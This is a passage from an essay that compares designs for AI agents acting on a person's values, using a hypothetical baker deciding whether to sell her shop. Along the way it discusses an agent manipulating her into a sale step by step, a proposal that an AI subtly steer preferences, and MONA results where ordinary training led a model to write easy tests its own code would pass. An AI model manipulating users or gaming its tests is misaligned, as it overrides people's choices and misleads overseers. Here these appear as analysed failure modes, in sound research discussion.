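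Yudkowsky's account of the difference doesn't remove this problem. For him, a "no" rules out a narrow range of futures, while a "yes" steers people into one. Running this shop for fifteen years is a narrow range, and everything else Ruth might do is a wide one, so a ban on staying seems to qualify easily as a "no". A designer could require any prohibition to leave her at least one option she would accept, such as extending the lease for a year.

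Yudkowsky also became less sure of the rule while writing the essay. He decided that it described a pleasant world to live in but might not belong in the AI's initial procedure. If changing that procedure required very wide agreement, people could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

### One look at the outcome

In the same essay, Yudkowsky considers a more direct check. Before the AI does anything irrevocable, a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes-or-no answer. He leaves open whether such a judge is necessary, which he expects the theory of safe AI to determine, and he thinks it would be hard to set one up safely.

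Yudkowsky doubts whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. A conscientious judge from 1800 could therefore have vetoed a much better world. Yudkowsky thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us however good it gets, so a judge can't treat horror as sufficient grounds for a veto.

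Limiting the judge to accepting or rejecting the outcome prevents them from redesigning it to suit their own tastes. But it also prevents them from asking for a small correction, so a judge who objects to one detail must either accept it or reject the whole outcome.

The design also depends on what happens after a 0. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad outcomes, and the programmers keep submitting revised versions. If they submit ten bad ones and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

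For a single principal, somebody also has to decide who the judge is. If Ruth is the judge, she sees herself in a flat with a small domestic oven and returns 0, so the design amounts to requiring her prior endorsement of the whole plan. If the judge is a broad-minded stranger, the plan may pass. The stranger's approval gives Ruth some protection against an agent that has gone badly wrong, but it doesn't protect her from a good plan that she doesn't want.

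### Approving one action at a time

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking for approval of actions instead of outcomes. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer, in this case Ruth, would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The overseer has to choose the ratings carefully. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If she gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

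This differs from training an agent to collect as much approval as possible, because the agent is supposed to predict what Ruth would think of an action, not change what she thinks. Flattering her into selling would score well only if she would approve, on consideration, of being flattered into it. The agent also differs from one that defers only while it is unsure of her values, because it needs a favourable rating from her even when it can predict the rating perfectly.

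Ruth might rate a harmful action highly if she didn't understand it, and an agent searching for high ratings could find such an action. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it wouldn't search for such mistakes unless she approved of the search. He at first doubted that a search that tests possible agents only by their behaviour could produce an agent like this. He later withdrew the doubt, but didn't claim to have solved the problem of how to build one.

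The design also limits what the agent can achieve. At chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepts this and hopes to improve the overseer and the agent together in small steps. He is wary of improving the overseer by imagining that she thinks for a very long time, because she might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. A few hours of thought at her own desk seems safer to him. His agent therefore relies on hypothetical endorsement, but from someone very like the actual Ruth.

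After a few hours' thought, Ruth would still give selling a low rating. She might give a high rating to extending the lease for a year and spending a month with her daughter while an assistant runs the shop. The visit could change her mind, and a series of steps that she approved one by one could end in a sale. This resembles how the earlier agent wore down her resistance by closing the shop first on Mondays and then on Tuesdays. But here Ruth would consider the visit at length, take into account that it might change her, and could rate it lower for that reason. This doesn't protect her if the agent can foresee an effect that she can't.

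MONA, a recent training method that David Lindner discusses on the podcast AXRP (2025), uses a related idea. At each step, it rewards an AI for how well it has done so far and for how much sense the action makes in the long term according to human judgement. In an experiment that Lindner and his colleagues published that year, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its program would pass. Under MONA, a later success couldn't make up for a poor test, and the model didn't learn the trick. This is encouraging evidence that approval of single actions can prevent some manipulation over several steps. But people find it much easier to judge a software test than how a month with her daughter will affect Ruth.

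### Adding up present preferences

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda aims to build a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, from what Ruth wants now rather than what she would want after years of reflection. It starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's own mental models between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Because people hold few of these in mind at once, the procedure also includes the answers they would give to short hypothetical questions. Armstrong excludes long chains of questions because they could create preferences instead of revealing them.

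The procedure then gives each preference a weight, extends it to new situations, and adds up the weights. Suppose her love of baking counts for 5 towards keeping the shop and her loyalty to her father for 3, while being near her daughter counts for 5 towards selling it and rest for 2. Keeping the shop wins by 8 to 7.

A person's wishes about their own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of those preferences. If Ruth wishes that she put family before work, this might raise the weight of being near her daughter from 5 to 7, and selling the bakery would win by 9 to 8. A vaguer wish might raise it only to 5.5, and keeping the bakery would still win. Armstrong insists that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong love. To avoid circularity, each meta-preference may refer only to preferences at lower levels. Armstrong leaves open how to handle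 meta-preferences that refer to themselves.

The result corrects a person's factual mistakes but doesn't otherwise improve their values. Someone who wants to date a particular person because he expects it to make him happy and respected is treated as wanting happiness and respect, and the AI would steer him away if he was deluded about the relationship. But a selfish or bigoted person would get a selfish or bigoted utility function. An agent built this way could therefore tell Ruth to keep the shop even though her idealised values favour selling it.

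Armstrong also admits that people tend to reject values just because they were imposed on them. If a machine tells you what you really prefer, he writes, you will almost inevitably answer "no!". He compares this to a preference for rejecting the result of any procedure that computes your preferences, and he considers the problem unsolved.

Suppose Ruth also gives a weight of 2 to making the decision herself. Keeping the shop by her own choice is now worth 10, a sale the agent imposes is worth 9, and a sale she chooses is worth 11. This is awkward because the agent does best if it can get her to choose the sale.

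Armstrong mentions two ways to make a person more likely to accept the AI's utility function. The AI could involve her in building it. Or, if designers were confident that the function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. A commenter objected that people who found out about the manipulation would rebel even more and trust the AI less. Even if Ruth never finds out that the agent manipulated her into selling, it is doubtful that she made the decision herself, so the sale may be worth only 9 after all.

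Armstrong thinks designers construct the utility function rather than discover it. One commenter concluded that once the designers have specified the procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Since Ruth has no true utility function on this view, her rejection can't show that the designers missed it, but it can show that they left something out, such as the weight she gives to deciding for herself.

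*Full toy model for preference learning* is a worked example that turns a simple agent's contradictory and incomplete preferences into a single utility function. The exercise suggested that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in the original agenda. For someone in Ruth's position, a different rule for combining them could easily reverse a one-point margin.

### Advice, and a clear yes

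One LessWrong commenter proposed that where people can recover from a mistake, the AI should only advise them. This rule gives the greatest weight to what Ruth actually chooses after hearing the explanation.

Both of Ruth's options are hard to reverse, so the rule doesn't settle who should decide. But reversibility is partly under an agent's control, and a good adviser could help by making the options easier to reverse. It could ask the landlord for a clause that lets her leave the lease after a year, or ask the buyer to wait. This would respect Ruth more than calculating whether the decision is too serious to leave to her.

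The commenter later allowed more intervention, saying that the AI should explain the danger and offer help just before something happens that a person would not want, though the person might still make the final decision "depending on the circumstances". Ruth and her agent would disagree about which circumstances leave the decision with her. The commenter also saw a loss of privacy, because an AI has to watch people closely to warn them before they get into trouble. And an adviser chooses what to mention, so leaving Ruth the decision doesn't protect her from the selective stories and flattery that can produce approval.

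eli_sennesh proposed a standard for approval that could be combined with any of these designs. It treats endorsement of an AI's plan like consent to sex: active enthusiasm is the minimum, and quiet acquiescence is a strong sign that the AI should stop. Designers should listen hardest to those who are horrified and those who merely go along, and should change the AI's goals until these people actively assent.

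This standard is a good safeguard against deference like that of the person in TheOtherDave's imagined test who asks, "who am I to argue with a computer?" If Ruth says "I suppose so, if you think it's best", she is deferring to the agent, and it has learned little about whether she approves. Under this standard, designers should also respond to a lack of enthusiasm by fixing the plan, although an agent can manufacture enthusiasm as well as approval.

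Enthusiasm is also the wrong thing to require in some cases. Ruth might think about the sale for a year, decide that it is right, and sign the papers in tears. She would have fully endorsed the sale without being enthusiastic about it. A better version would require a definite, considered "yes" and allow her to be miserable about it.

### Six agents and one bakery

| Design | Whose approval counts, and when | What happens to the bakery | How it can fail Ruth |
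|---|---|---|---|
| Distant wishes forbid but rarely command | An improved Ruth's, hypothetically | The agent doesn't sell, but may stop her signing the long lease | She loses the shop because the agent has blocked the alternative |
| Last Judge | The judge's, before anything happens | If Ruth is the judge, she vetoes the sale; a stranger may let it through | Her veto blocks a good plan, or somebody else's approval replaces hers |
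| Approval-directed agent | Ruth's after a few hours' thought, hypothetically, for each action | The agent extends the lease briefly and arranges a visit | It misses good plans whose point she can't yet see |
| Armstrong's synthesis | None directly; her present preferences and her wishes about them count | The agent narrowly favours a sale, provided she chooses it | It has a reason to manipulate her into choosing |
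| Adviser | Ruth's actual choice, after an explanation | She probably signs, with a clause that lets her leave | She ignores good advice, or the adviser slants it |
| Active assent | Ruth's actual and enthusiastic approval, beforehand | She keeps the shop | A sad but considered "yes" doesn't count |

Several of these agents would delay, which seems right when waiting does little harm. But if the buyer withdraws and nobody else makes an offer, Ruth may agree with the agent a year later and be unable to act on it. By her own idealised values, the agent that waited for her approval would then have served her worse than one that sold at once. Someone who prefers the cautious agent has to accept this loss, either because agents that sell at once will often be wrong or because the decision was hers.

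A capable agent may be able to avoid the conflict. In a LessWrong discussion about a person who wants a blue box because they think it contains a diamond, one participant proposed letting them take it, persuading them that they really wanted the red box, and then giving them the red box. This won't work if the blue box would kill them violently. Another participant answered that a very powerful AI would build a third box, put a diamond in it and paint it blue.

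For Ruth, the third box might be a bakery in her daughter's town. If she loves baking and wants to be near her family, this would satisfy both her present wishes and her idealised ones, and she might quickly agree. It wouldn't work if she loves the particular shop her father founded. But an agent that overrules her without first looking for such a plan has not served her values as well as it could.

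### What AI companies have written

The two best-known public documents about how AI assistants should behave also combine these approaches. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on one of them, which it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, this document "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though the models might not always live up to it. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, and Joe Carlsmith, who in an earlier essay found no neutral way to idealise a person's values, wrote significant parts.

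*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) uses hypothetical endorsement to judge reliance on Claude, accepting the kinds that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

The guidance gives more weight to people's actual decisions when it discusses autonomy. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and may carry out a request after voicing concerns about it. The guidance describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and flattery and manipulation as corrosive. An assistant following it would presumably tell Ruth its worries about the lease and then help her sign it. If she began asking the assistant every evening what to do with her life, it would have to consider whether she would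 endorse that habit on reflection.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that one section explained how the model "balances user autonomy with precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse". The February 2025 version also said that if a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and, once the user understood the concern, respect their decision. This is the kind of prior endorsement, with an explanation, that TheOtherDave asked about, and it is close to the adviser's design.

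These documents guide assistants that mostly answer requests, so they don't need to specify what an agent should do when it could sell a bakery without being asked. They also leave much to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues class the Model Spec, along with training methods based on written constitutions, as "values-as-text", meaning that they state values in ordinary language without defining what a value is or how values are structured. The model has to interpret the words, and designers have to keep revising vague principles that fail in new situations.

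The phrase "on reflection" illustrates the difficulty because it doesn't specify how long the person reflects. Ruth would reject the sale after reflecting for an afternoon but endorse it after a year, and an assistant can't tell from the phrase which judgement counts. If it chose the later one, it would be acting for present users on the judgement of people they have not yet become.

### Asking people whether a system has understood them

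An agent can also ask for approval earlier, after it forms a view of someone's values but before it acts on that view. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) tested this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tried their interview method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot.

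The researchers then showed participants pairs of values, with stories of people who had moved from one to the other, and asked whether those people had become wiser. The answers form a "moral graph" that links each value to ones that participants consider wiser for the same situation. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

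These are high figures for questions about subjects like abortion, and they suggest that people can recognise a careful description of what they care about. But the participants approved of a description and a process without having lived with the actions of an AI that used the graph. Ruth could likewise fully agree with a description that says she cares about her family, her father's memory and good bread, and still be appalled by the plan an agent derives from it.

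The graph also idealises people in an unusual way, by letting other participants decide which changes make someone wiser. This avoids guessing what Ruth would think in two hundred years, and it can draw on the experience of people who have already faced her choice. But if Ruth's own agent used this method, it would replace part of her judgement with other people's. If most participants think it wiser to put family before a business, that is useful advice for Ruth, but it isn't yet her view.

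Joon Sung Park and colleagues later tested how well a system can learn what people say now. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), they interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build a language-model agent of each person. The agents predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This comparison is fair because an agent can't be expected to match a person's answers more consistently than the person does.

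Such an agent would probably predict that Ruth will refuse to sell. An approval-directed agent could use that prediction because it needs to know how she would rate its actions, and an adviser could use it to decide what to explain first. But the prediction doesn't show what she would want after a year of visits. To test a prediction about that, researchers would have to record what an agent expects people to endorse, let them gain the experience without steering them towards the predicted answer, and ask them again.
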